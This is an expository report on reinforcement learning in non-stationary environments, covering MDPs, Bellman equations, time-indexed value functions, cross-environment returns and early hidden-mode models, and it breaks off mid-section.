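# Lifelong reinforcement learning in changing environments: non-stationary Markov decision processes

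## Markov decision processes, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most of its theory assumes that the agent's environment follows fixed rules. In lifelong reinforcement learning, which many authors call "continual", the environment can change, so the agent has to keep earning reward while machines wear out, customers change their minds and new options appear. The mathematics of lifelong reinforcement learning builds directly on the standard model for fixed environments, the Markov decision process (MDP).

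### The model

The textbook account comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, whose third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state. Five components, (S, A, P, R, γ), specify an MDP completely:

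- S is the set of states, the situations the agent can be in.
- A is the set of actions.
- P gives the transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R gives the rewards: R(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery gives a reward of −3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with some probability and otherwise drains it to low. The states, actions and a handful of such probabilities and rewards fully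 specify the MDP.

The Markov condition is that the next state and reward can depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's chapter treats this as a requirement on how the designer describes the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

The chapter also treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors, linkages and sensors. Wear in a motor therefore counts as a change in the environment, even though the motor is inside the robot.

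### Policies and returns

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Learning consists of improving the policy. The measure of success is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two purposes for the discount factor γ. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also makes earlier rewards worth more. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance of stopping. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe a process that continues after each step with probability γ, which gives it an effective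 horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps for γ = 0.9.

A very small MDP is enough to show most of what goes wrong when environments change. It has one state and two actions, left and right. Left pays 1, right pays 0, both lead back to the same state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Call this environment M1. An agent that always goes left collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

An agent that always goes right collects 0, and one that tosses a fair coin at every step can expect 5.

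### Values and the Bellman equation

Transitions, rewards and policies can all involve chance, so the return is in general a random quantity. The value function V(s) is its expectation: what the agent can expect to collect if it starts in state s and follows the policy π from there on. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, and the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states how:

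V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. For "always left" in M1, the equation becomes V = 1 + 0.9V, whose only solution is V = 10. This matches the sum above without requiring us to add infinitely many terms.

A second version of the equation finds the best policy by replacing the average over the policy's actions with a maximum over all actions. In M1, always going left is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, while going right now and left ever after is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Left is the better action, and the difference of 1 is the reward the agent misses by going right once.

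The same equation gives an algorithm called value iteration. It starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. For M1, a first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching 10. Murphy gives the general result that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

All of this takes P and R as known. A learning agent usually has to estimate them, or estimate the values directly, from the transitions it experiences.

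The expected return of 10 depends on both the policy and the environment. *CHIRPs* (Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues, 2024), a paper on lifelong learning, makes this explicit by writing the environment inside the expectation, so that E[G | M1, always left] = 10. Most textbooks leave the environment out, since the label is redundant when there is only one, but it will be important later in this report.

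### What "stationary" assumes

An environment is stationary if its components are the same at every step. The agent's state can still change, as long as the rules governing those changes stay the same. Likewise, a stationary policy applies the same rule π(a | s) at every step.

For a fixed MDP with an infinite horizon and discounting, some stationary policy is always optimal. An agent in state s at step 5 faces the same probabilities, rewards and endless future as an agent in state s at step 5,000, so whatever is best for one is best for the other. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take this result from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs and add that in a changing environment the optimal policy generally depends on time.

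The optimal policy can also be deterministic, meaning that it chooses actions without randomness. Choosing randomly between two actions gives a weighted average of their expected returns, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. In M1, going left with probability p has an expected return of 10p, which is largest at p = 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that other optimal policies may exist, including random ones and ones that depend on the whole history. The theorem guarantees only that the agent can ignore them without reducing its expected return.

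*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof that every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy. The proof is restricted to stationary policies from the start, whereas Puterman's begins with policies that can vary over time and then shows that stationary ones suffice.

The theorem depends on the infinite horizon. If the task stops after a known number of steps, the best action generally depends on how many steps remain, as Gazi and colleagues point out. For example, the can-collecting robot has no reason to recharge when only one step remains. So a policy may need to depend on time even in a fixed environment, and a time-dependent policy does not prove that the environment has changed.

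Stationarity also lets the agent pool old and new experience. Every transition it has recorded is a sample from the same P and R, so its averages converge on the true values. If the environment changes, the old transitions are samples from a P and R that no longer apply. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that the agent also has no samples from future time steps.

The assumption worked well for an agent, discussed by Gazi and colleagues, that beat champion human drivers in the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then ran the finished policy with no further learning. Opponents varied from race to race, but the states, actions, rewards and physics stayed essentially the same. Gazi and colleagues contrast this with systems that interact with people, where both the people and the technology can change within a few years.

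### Episodes and unbroken lives

In many tasks the interaction is divided into episodes, such as games of chess or runs through a maze. After each episode ends, the next begins from either a standard starting state or a randomly drawn one. Sutton and Barto's chapter distinguishes these from continuing tasks, which go on without limit, such as controlling an industrial process or a robot with a long life span. Some tasks fit either description. For example, balancing a pole on a cart can be treated as a series of separate attempts, or as one endless attempt with a penalty of 1 each time the pole falls.

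Whether the agent learns in repeated episodes or over one unbroken life is largely a matter of convenience in a fixed environment, but in a changing one it determines what the agent can learn. Adding the time to the state formally turns a changing MDP into a fixed one, so that "in the kitchen at step 40" and "in the kitchen at step 41" become different states. Lecarpentier and Rachelson observe that this works well if the agent can replay the same stretch of time as often as it likes. An agent with a single unbroken life reaches step 40 only once, so it cannot explore along the time axis and never sees any state twice.

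Many experiments on changing environments still use episodes because simulators are easy to reset. In these experiments, a reset restores the agent's starting state, but the rules may well differ from those of the previous episode.

### Regret, hidden states and measures of change

Regret is the expected total reward of acting optimally from the start minus the agent's own expected total. Without discounting, an M1 agent that tries right three times before settling on left has a regret of 3. For fixed episodic MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Murphy gives the best achievable worst-case regret as proportional to √(HSAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step tends to zero. Analysts can compute regret in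 simulations but hardly ever in the field, because it requires knowing the optimal value, as Gazi and colleagues stress. When the environment changes, theorists usually compare the agent with the best policy for each moment and call the total shortfall dynamic regret.

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. The agent receives only observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door but cannot tell which of many doors it is. The best it can do is keep a probability distribution over the possible states and update it with each observation, but computing the optimal policy exactly this way is generally intractable. Gazi and colleagues point out that data from a POMDP can look as if the rules were changing even when they are constant, because something the agent cannot see is changing.

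A function of time is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at any two moments differ by at most L times the time between them, so L limits how fast the function can change. If the reward for left in M1 starts at 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.01 per step, it cannot fall below 0.5 within the next 50 steps, and an agent that knows the constant can rely on this bound when planning.

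Rewards are numbers, so the gap between an old and a new reward is easy to measure. Transitions are probability distributions, and many authors compare them using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For example, if a robot's step forward always used to land in the intended cell of a grid but now slips one cell sideways with probability 0.2, the distance between the old and new transitions is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If it slipped three cells with the same probability, the distance would be 0.6.

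Lecarpentier and Rachelson prefer the Wasserstein distance because it is sensitive to how far apart the outcomes are. Total variation, a common alternative, counts only how much probability has moved, so it gives 0.2 for both slips. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure, is infinite for two distributions with no outcome in common, however close together the outcomes are. Their model of gradual change uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far transitions can move per step, measured by the Wasserstein distance. If the limit is 0.01, the chance of slipping takes at least 20 steps to rise from zero to one in five.

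### How each component can change

Birkbeck and colleagues hold the discount factor fixed because practitioners mostly treat it as a setting to tune. The other four components of the MDP all change in ordinary life, so a changing environment is a sequence of fixed MDPs.

Transitions change when a car's tyres wear down, because the same braking then takes longer to stop it. They also change with the surroundings. Lecarpentier and Rachelson mention a glider in moving air and a vehicle navigating shifting congestion, and *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) addresses traffic signal control.

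Rewards change when a user tires of a kind of music and starts to skip songs they used to like. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a robot earns 10 for touching an object and is later punished for touching it. The guide distinguishes this from the arrival of an unfamiliar object that the robot should leave alone. In that case the robot has to learn about the new object, but what it knew about the first one is still true.

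The available actions change when a shop adds or withdraws a product that its recommender system can suggest. Several components can also change at once. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity, was deployed first among sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then twice among adults with hypertension in the Northwest, and then among adults with obesity in the Southwest. Gazi and colleagues use it as a running example of a system whose designers must revise the learning algorithm between deployments as well as let it learn during them.

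The states an agent can distinguish change when a sensor breaks or somebody installs a new one. A tutoring program that gains an eye tracker can distinguish students it could not previously tell apart, but its old policy doesn't specify how to treat them differently. A drone with a damaged sensor, one of the cases that Birkbeck and colleagues raise, can no longer distinguish some situations, so its MDP becomes partially observable.

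## A changing environment written as a sequence of static ones

Worn tyres, bored listeners, new products and broken sensors all fit into one formula. Birkbeck and colleagues attach a time t to every component of the MDP except the discount factor:

M_L(t) = (S(t), A(t), R(t), P(t), γ)

For any particular t, this is an ordinary MDP. A car has one set of transition probabilities on the day it leaves the factory and another on day 400, when its tyres are worn, but everything in the previous section applies on either day. An MDP with all its components fixed in this way is a static MDP, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson call a snapshot. Birkbeck and colleagues assign a number to each distinct static MDP that occurs as M_L(t) changes.

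The components can change discretely, as when a shop withdraws a product overnight, or continuously, as when a tyre wears. Birkbeck and colleagues call a mix of the two semi-continuous change, as when a bearing wears for months and then snaps. Most earlier work on continual learning used abrupt switches between separate tasks, according to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), which models gradual change instead. In its environment, a hidden quantity ω drifts over time and alters the transition probabilities, while the states, actions, rewards and discount factor stay the same. Old conditions can come back because ω can return to values near its earlier ones.

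*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt by reading a record of their recent experience, puts a time index on seven components of the environment, including the discount factor and the rule that turns states into observations. It counts the environment as changing if at least one of them changes. One of its cases is a change in what the actions mean, as when button 2 starts to do what button 3 used to do. In the notation above, this is a change in P.

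The static MDP at a given moment can cover many different problems. *Keep Rehearsing and Refining* (2026) studies programs that plan delivery routes. Each planning problem is a small MDP, in which the state is the problem plus the route so far, the action is the next stop, and the reward is, for example, minus the length of the tour. The distribution of problems differs at every time step. A new objective changes the rewards, and a new constraint on the vehicles changes the transitions. This still fits the formula, because drawing a problem at random and then solving it is a single MDP with a random starting state.

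M_L(t) depends on time alone. If the agent's own actions cause the change, as when a recommender system shifts its users' tastes, the sequence of MDPs also depends on those actions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) treats "continual", "lifelong" and "non-stationary" reinforcement learning as names for one subject. It classifies these problems by which components of the MDP change and what drives the change.

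### Why such a sequence always exists

An agent acts at discrete time steps. Even if the environment changes continuously between steps 7 and 8, the agent chooses an action at step 7, and some probability distribution, P(7), governs what it finds at step 8. Each step likewise has its own reward function. The list of static MDPs for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore describes the environment completely, even if no two of them are alike. Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out that one can generate a whole run from this list by drawing the first transition from the first MDP, the second from the second, and so on.

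The list is indexed by step rather than by elapsed time, which matters if some steps take longer than others. A delivery robot may need ten seconds to cross a corridor and five minutes to wait for a lift, and its environment will have changed more after the wait. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that all steps take the same time, but note that any limit on the speed of change should apply to elapsed time.

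The word "stationary" can mislead because it has different meanings in statistics and reinforcement learning. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents both meanings. In statistics, a series of observations is strictly stationary if shifting all the observation times by the same amount leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. Suppose the can-collecting robot starts every morning with a high battery. The chance of a high battery is 1 at the first step and lower an hour later, so the series of battery levels is not stationary in the statistical sense. The robot's MDP is still stationary because the rules that move the battery from high to low never change.

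Writing a changing environment as a sequence of static MDPs does not guarantee that an agent can learn in it. Let M2 be a second one-state environment, identical to M1 except that the rewards are swapped, so left gives 0 and right gives 1. Before every step, a fair coin toss hidden from the agent selects M1 or M2. The result is a sequence of static MDPs. An agent that knew the tosses in advance could get a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 10. Without that knowledge, the agent's expected return is 5, whatever it does and however long it has been learning, because past rewards don't help it predict the next toss.

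The same environment can also be described as one fixed MDP in which each action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. No experience would let the agent distinguish the two descriptions. The agent's 5 is optimal for the fixed MDP, but measured against the sequence it falls short by half a unit of reward per step, forever, and no algorithm could close the gap.

*Fast TRAC* (2024), a paper on training methods for lifelong agents, states that we should not expect meaningful learning when change is arbitrary and has no structure. Lecarpentier and Rachelson also exclude chaotic change, which they call unrealistic and hard to solve. Positive results therefore depend on a further assumption about how one static MDP relates to the next, for example that jumps are rare, that drift is slow, or that old environments return.

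### The return in a named environment

The policy "always left", which is worth 10 in M1, is worth nothing in M2. Its expected return has no definite value until somebody names the environment:

E[G | M1, always left] = 10
E[G | M2, always left] = 0

This quantity is the conditional return. Averaging over environments removes the condition but discards most of what we want to know. Suppose M1 and M2 are equally likely, and whichever one is drawn stays in place forever.

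| Policy | Return in M1 | Return in M2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try left once, then keep to the action that pays | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The first three policies have the same average, but "always left" is perfect in M1 and worthless in M2, "always right" is the reverse, and the coin-tosser is mediocre in both. Someone who knows that M2 is in force needs the M2 column, because the average doesn't distinguish "always right" from "always left".

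If we have to choose a policy before we know the environment, an average return of 9.5 is a good reason to prefer the policy that tries left and then adapts. That policy depends on the history, since its second action depends on its first reward. In a fixed and known MDP we could ignore such policies without losing any return, but here they nearly double the average.

The coin-tosser also shows that a steady return doesn't prove a steady environment, since it earns 5 both before and after a switch from M1 to M2. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) accordingly ties stationarity to all policies, since every policy's performance stays constant if the environment is fixed. A change in even one policy's performance therefore shows that the environment has changed.

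Birkbeck and colleagues ran into the problem with averages in their experiments, which used ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one experiment, the agents learned the tasks one after another, and the score counted successes on all ten. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trained a single policy with no special provision for new tasks, came last of five methods. In another, the task changed at random with 10% probability after each episode, and the score counted only the current task. Soft actor-critic came second with a success rate of 64.9%, compared with 79.7% for the best method. Two methods built for lifelong learning had success rates of 16.1% and 10.6%.

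The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring, because the schedule of tasks also changed, and the two specialised methods assume that the agent has mastered one task before the next arrives. Still, Birkbeck and colleagues reasonably conclude that a score over all tasks can hide strong performance on the current one, since it also counts failures on the others.

### Running an old policy in a new environment

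An agent that has learned in one environment usually carries its policy into the next. The expected return of that policy in the new environment is called the cross-environment return. The best policy of M1 has a cross-environment return of 0 in M2. Birkbeck and colleagues need this quantity to measure how much return an old policy loses when the environment changes, and they ask when it exists.

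If only the rewards or the transition probabilities change, it always exists, because the old policy still selects an available action in every state and the new environment determines the rewards and next states. M2 is an example.

If M1 gains a third action, "up", with a reward of 2, the old policy "always left" still earns 10, but the best policy, "always up", earns 20. The agent's return hasn't changed, but it is now half of the best possible return. An agent that monitors only its own rewards would not detect this.

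If "left" is removed from M1 instead, the return of "always left" is undefined rather than 0, because a removed action has no reward, not even 0, and no next state. A real system will do something when its program issues an impossible command, such as ignore it or raise an error, but then the return depends on that fallback as well as on the policy.

New states cause a subtler difficulty, because the old policy has no rule for them. Call M1's only state A, and suppose that going left in A now leads to a new state B with probability 0.1. In B, left gives a reward of 0, right gives 1, and the agent stays there forever. If we extend the old policy to go left in B, its expected return from A is about 5.26. If we extend it to go right in B, its expected return from A is 10. Both extensions agree with everything the agent learned in M1, so the old policy alone doesn't determine a return.

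The general condition follows from the Bellman equation, with the old policy and the new environment put into it:

V(s) = Σₐ π_old(a | s) · [R_new(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P_new(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

The right-hand side is defined in a state s only if π_old has a rule for s and every action that rule can select is still available, with R_new and P_new defined for it. The same must hold in every state that π_old can reach from s in the new environment.

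Birkbeck and colleagues state a simpler and stricter condition, that the new environment contains all the old actions and no new states. Their paper gives the inclusion between the state sets correctly, then immediately prints it backwards. The derivation needs every state in the new environment to be in the old one as well.

The strict condition is sufficient but not necessary. Removing "right" from M1 violates it, but "always left" still earns 10. Adding a state is also harmless if the old policy can never reach it.

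The condition can also hold in only one direction. M1's best policy can run in the environment with the extra action "up", but that environment's best policy, "always up", can't run in M1. A cross-environment return therefore depends on which environment the policy comes from and which one it runs in.

A neural network policy is rarely undefined in a state, because the network returns some action for any input in the right format. The cross-environment return is therefore formally defined, but in new states it reflects whatever the network happens to do with inputs it never saw in training.

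### When the environment does not hold still

The conditional return E[G | M1, always left] = 10 assumes that M1 lasts forever, which is generally false in a lifelong setting.

Suppose M1 becomes M2 after five steps, a discrete change. "Always left" then collects

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 4.10

and nothing afterwards. Now suppose the change is continuous, and the pay for left falls by 0.01 at each step until it reaches zero. The return is about 9.1. For a mixture of the two, let the pay fall by 0.01 a step for five steps and then drop to zero, and the return is 4.02.

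In all of these cases the first step takes place in M1. If we condition on the current static MDP and hold it fixed, we get 10 every time. To get the return the agent will really collect, we have to condition on the whole coming sequence:

E[G | M1, M1, M1, M1, M1, M2, M2, …, always left] = 4.10

The return with M1 held fixed measures how well the policy suits present conditions. The return over the sequence is what the agent can expect to receive, and computing it requires knowing or assuming something about the future.

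How far apart they are depends on how quickly the environment changes compared with how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards beyond a few dozen steps hardly count. If M1 lasted for 50 steps before the switch, the return would be 9.95, and treating M1 as permanent would be harmless. With a discount factor of 0.99, "always left" has a return of 100 in a permanent M1 but only about 37 under the slow decline of 0.01 per step. The more patient agent therefore loses nearly two thirds of its return to the same decline that reduced the other agent's return by 9%.

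Lecarpentier and Rachelson make the same distinction for agents that plan. An agent that plans with the current snapshot estimates a state's value as if the snapshot were permanent, so in a changing environment the estimate generally differs from the true value. In the one-state examples, this error does no harm if the agent sees each new snapshot and replans at every step. The agent goes left while M1 lasts and right as soon as M2 begins, which is optimal.

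Planning from a snapshot does damage when an action has lasting consequences. For example, suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms, and the door then locks permanently. The first room gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0.8, so under the snapshot the first is worth 10 and the second 8. If the first room stops giving rewards after five steps, its true value is 4.10, and by the time the snapshot reflects the change, the agent can't leave.

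### Values that depend on time

To handle the whole sequence, Lecarpentier and Rachelson give the value function a time index. V_t(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards, for an agent that is in state s at step t. It goes together with a function Q_t(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s at step t and following the policy after that. With R_t(s, a) for the expected reward of an action taken at step t, the two are related by

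Q_t(s, a) = R_t(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P_t(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = Σₐ π_t(a | s) · Q_t(s, a)

In the Bellman equation for a fixed MDP, the same unknown function V appears on both sides, so we could solve V = 1 + 0.9V for "always left". When the MDP changes over time, V_t depends on V_{t+1}, which depends on V_{t+2}, and so on. We solve these equations by starting at a time whose values we know and working backwards.

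In an environment that is M1 for steps 1 to 5 and M2 from step 6, "always left" earns nothing from step 6 on, so V_6 = 0. Then V_5 = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, V_4 = 1.9, V_3 = 2.71, V_2 = 3.44 and V_1 = 4.10. The state and policy stay the same throughout, but the value shrinks as the switch gets closer.

The best policy for this environment is to go left for five steps and right from then on, which earns 1 at every step and so has a return of 10. A policy that applies the same rule at every step can't match it. "Always left" gets 4.10, "always right" gets 5.90, and a fixed mixture of the two lands somewhere in between. The theorem that some stationary policy is always optimal fails as soon as the MDP changes. (Oddly, "always right", the worst policy in M1, is the best of the unchanging ones here, even for an agent that starts in M1.)

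A time-indexed MDP with finitely many states and actions still has a deterministic optimal policy, provided that the policy can have a separate rule π_t for each step. Chen and Allen (2025) prove this in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*.

An endless sequence has no last step to work backwards from. Chen and Allen therefore pick a cut-off time H, set all values there to zero, and make one backward pass. They prove that the values for any earlier step converge to the true ones as H grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, cutting off 50 steps ahead changes the value by at most about 0.05. The calculation is simpler than value iteration in that it visits each state once per time step instead of sweeping through the same states until the values converge. But it requires knowing P_t and R_t in advance for every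 step up to H.

### Time as part of the state

Adding the time to the state, as in "in the kitchen at step 40", removes the time indices. V_t(s) becomes the value of the state (t, s), and a time-dependent policy over the original states becomes a stationary policy over the new ones.

Chen and Allen tested how much the time index helps a learning agent. In their Tricky Gridworld, a robot has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right corner of a grid with 8 columns and 3 rows. It loses about 10 points per step, with some random noise. In columns 5, 6 and 7, a wind blows the robot two, three and four cells to the left, respectively, but the wind pauses on a six-step cycle. Column 5 is calm at step 0 of each cycle, column 6 at steps 1 to 4, and column 7 at step 5.

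The wind lengthens the robot's quickest route from nine steps to twelve. To finish in twelve, the robot must be in column 5 at step 6, in column 6 from step 7 to step 10, in column 7 at step 11, and at the target at step 12.

While it waits in column 6, the robot must take three actions other than moving right, and then move right. A policy with one fixed action per cell can't do this because the column has only three cells, so after three other actions the robot is always in a cell where it has already done something other than move right. It will either leave too early or wait until the wind returns.

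Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, searches for this kind of policy, and it failed to improve in Chen and Allen's experiment. The same algorithm found the twelve-step route when its estimates were also indexed by time. Chen and Allen plot only one run of each, but more runs of ordinary Q-learning would hardly have changed the result, since no fixed rule can cross the grid.

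With 24 cells, four actions and episodes of up to 200 steps, indexing by step number increases the table of estimates from 96 entries to 19,200. A designer who knew that the wind repeats every six steps would need only 576 entries, because the rules depend on the step number only through its place in that cycle.

A more serious problem is that the time-indexed algorithm relied on every episode replaying the same wind from step 0. Chen and Allen's proof that it converges assumes that the agent tries every action in every reachable state at every time step infinitely often. An agent with one unbroken life can't do that, because it passes through each time step only once. Its table would have data in at most one entry per step, and those entries would never be useful again.

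Such an agent can learn only if different moments have something in common, as they do in the gridworld. If the state consists of the agent's cell and the current point in the wind's cycle, an agent with a single long life would encounter each combination many times, and ordinary Q-learning would apply.

A similar construction works for causes of change that the agent can't observe. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* notes that any source of change can be included in a hidden state, which makes the whole environment a stationary POMDP. The agent still gets only one sequence of interaction, so the paper makes the problem tractable by adding an assumption about how any policy's performance develops over that sequence. Hidden-mode models, which date from the 1990s, instead restrict the hidden part of the state to a variable that indicates which static MDP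 is in force.

### A discount factor that changes

Unlike Birkbeck and colleagues, Chen and Allen let the discount factor vary with time and with the transition the agent makes, and they argue from finance that this is natural. Analysts who price bonds often use a different interest rate for each future date. A discount factor can even exceed 1 when interest rates are negative, as they were in Japan for eight years from February 2016, because money next year is then worth more to a depositor than money now.

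In their model, the weight on a future reward is the product of the discount factors between now and that reward. If the next three factors are 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, a reward three steps ahead has a weight of 0.9 × 1.1 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79.

With factors above 1 the return could grow without limit, so other conditions must replace the usual requirement that γ be less than 1. The rewards must be bounded and no factor may be negative. The weights on all future rewards must add up to no more than a fixed number M1 along every possible path, and the product of the largest possible factors must shrink to zero over time. For a constant factor of 0.9 the weights add up to 10, so M1 is the usual 1/(1 − γ). A task that stops after a known number of steps is also a special case, with a discount factor of 0 from the last step onwards and no adjustment to the rewards.

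Chen and Allen also use the varying factor to steer an agent. In the Tricky Gridworld, future rewards are negative on average, so a factor above 1 on entering a cell makes later rewards count as worse. They set the factor to 1.02 for two cells and 0.999 elsewhere. A planner that knew the rules of the grid then chose a different twelve-step route that avoided both cells. Agents that learned from experience were less reliable. The returns of the time-indexed Q-learner varied more, and with the noisier rewards the learning agents didn't consistently avoid the cells.

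This use of the discount factor differs from the others in this section. The grid stayed the same when the factor changed. Whether a changing discount factor counts as a changing environment is largely a matter of convention, but it changes which policy is best, so an agent that keeps its old policy can do worse, just as it would if the rewards had changed.

### The return from now on

An agent in the middle of its only life has no use for a measure that starts at step 1, since the early rewards have come and gone. Liotet, Vidaich and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization*, define a return that starts from the present. If the current step is T, the β-step-ahead expected return of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards it can expect over the next β steps:

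J_{T,β} = E[r_{T+1} + γ·r_{T+2} + … + γ^{β−1}·r_{T+β}]

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises J_{0,H}, the return over a task of H steps, and the agent can practise for as many episodes as it needs. In the lifelong version, the agent sees a single episode of length T and must then maximise J_{T,∞}, the return from step T onward. It has no separate periods for learning and testing, because the rewards it receives while learning also count.

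Which of two policies earns more can depend on how many steps ahead the return counts. In the earlier environment that switches from M1 to M2 after step 5, an agent that has just finished step 3 earns 1.9 over the next two steps with "always left" and nothing with "always right". Over the next five steps, left still earns 1.9 but right earns 2.20. Over an endless future, right earns 8.1. Anyone who reports a lifelong return therefore has to state the starting step, how far ahead the return looks, and the sequence of environments it covers.

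Liotet and colleagues describe two ways to make the agent's behaviour depend on time. The traditional way is to add the time to the state, so that the policy maps a state and a time to an action. They instead use a hyper-policy, which takes only the time and outputs the settings of an ordinary policy. That policy then chooses actions from the state alone. For example, a heating controller's policy might be "heat if the room is colder than θ degrees", and the hyper-policy would move θ up and down with the seasons. This can be easier because the best θ may follow a simple curve through the year, even though the controller turns the heating on and off in no simple pattern.

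Either way, the agent has data only from the past and needs an estimate for the future. To do this, Liotet and colleagues assume that the expected reward of any fixed policy is Lipschitz continuous in time. If the constant is small, the agent can use recent experience to predict the near future well. With the jump from M1 to M2, the constant must be at least 1, which is the whole range of the rewards, so the assumption rules out nothing.

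Under this assumption they put an upper limit on the bias of their estimate, meaning how far off it is on average. The limit grows with how fast the environment changes and how fast the hyper-policy changes the agent's behaviour. If neither the environment nor the behaviour changes, the estimate is unbiased. Adapting quickly lets the agent follow the environment more closely, but it also makes the agent's past actions less like its future ones, so its records become a poorer basis for predicting how it will do.

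## Hidden modes and change detection, 1994 to 2006

An agent with a single life can learn from its past experience only if the future resembles some part of it. In the mid-1990s, researchers on lifelong learning looked for similarities between successive tasks. From 1999, others assumed that earlier environments would return and studied how an agent could recognise them.

### Learning that builds on earlier learning

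Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". The agent builds complicated skills on simpler ones it already has. Ring's program, CHILD, extended its neural network as it learned. After solving one task, it could learn similar but harder tasks faster.

*A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994) describes a robot that faces many tasks over its lifetime, with the same surroundings and the same body. In MDP terms, the transition probabilities stay fixed while the rewards change from task to task. What the robot learns about the effects of its actions therefore remains true when it gets a new goal.

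Thrun tested the idea on Xavier, a mobile robot that had to drive to a marked target in a laboratory. Seven neural networks, one per action, had already learned to predict Xavier's next sensor readings from its current ones. The learning algorithm used them to calculate how slightly different readings would have changed the value of each action, so it also learned about similar situations from each attempt. Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with the networks and 24 without them. When the target could be anywhere, the figures were 25 and 35.

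Training the networks took up to 3,000 examples from about 700 attempts. The networks saved only five or ten attempts, but almost all the examples were by-products of other experiments, and the same networks could be reused for every later task. In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) argued that robots need this kind of transfer to learn control in complex settings within a moderate time.

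In this early work, "lifelong" meant that learning earlier tasks should make later ones easier. Xavier did not have to detect changes in its goal.

*Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning* (Ring, 2005) came closer to that problem by defining the expected return of a policy given the agent's whole history of observations, rewards and actions. In the notation used earlier, this is E[G | h, π], with the history h in place of a named environment. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the agent is in M1 or M2 forever. Before the first step, "always left" has an expected return of 5. After the agent has gone left once and received 1, the same policy has an expected return of 10, because the agent now knows which environment it is in.

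Ring's proposed agent repeatedly fits a model to the history, uses it to predict the rewards of a policy, and changes the policy to increase them. The paper leaves the form of the model open and reports no experiments.

### The hidden-mode model

Choi, Yeung and Zhang's *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (1999) proposed the hidden-mode MDP, a specific form of non-stationary MDP. One of its examples is a lift in an office building, which might have a morning rush hour, an evening rush hour and a quiet period. Each of these modes is a static MDP with its own pattern of passengers. The controller can see where the lift is and which calls are waiting, but has to infer the mode from the calls. An emergency meeting can change the mode at any moment, regardless of what the lift has been doing.

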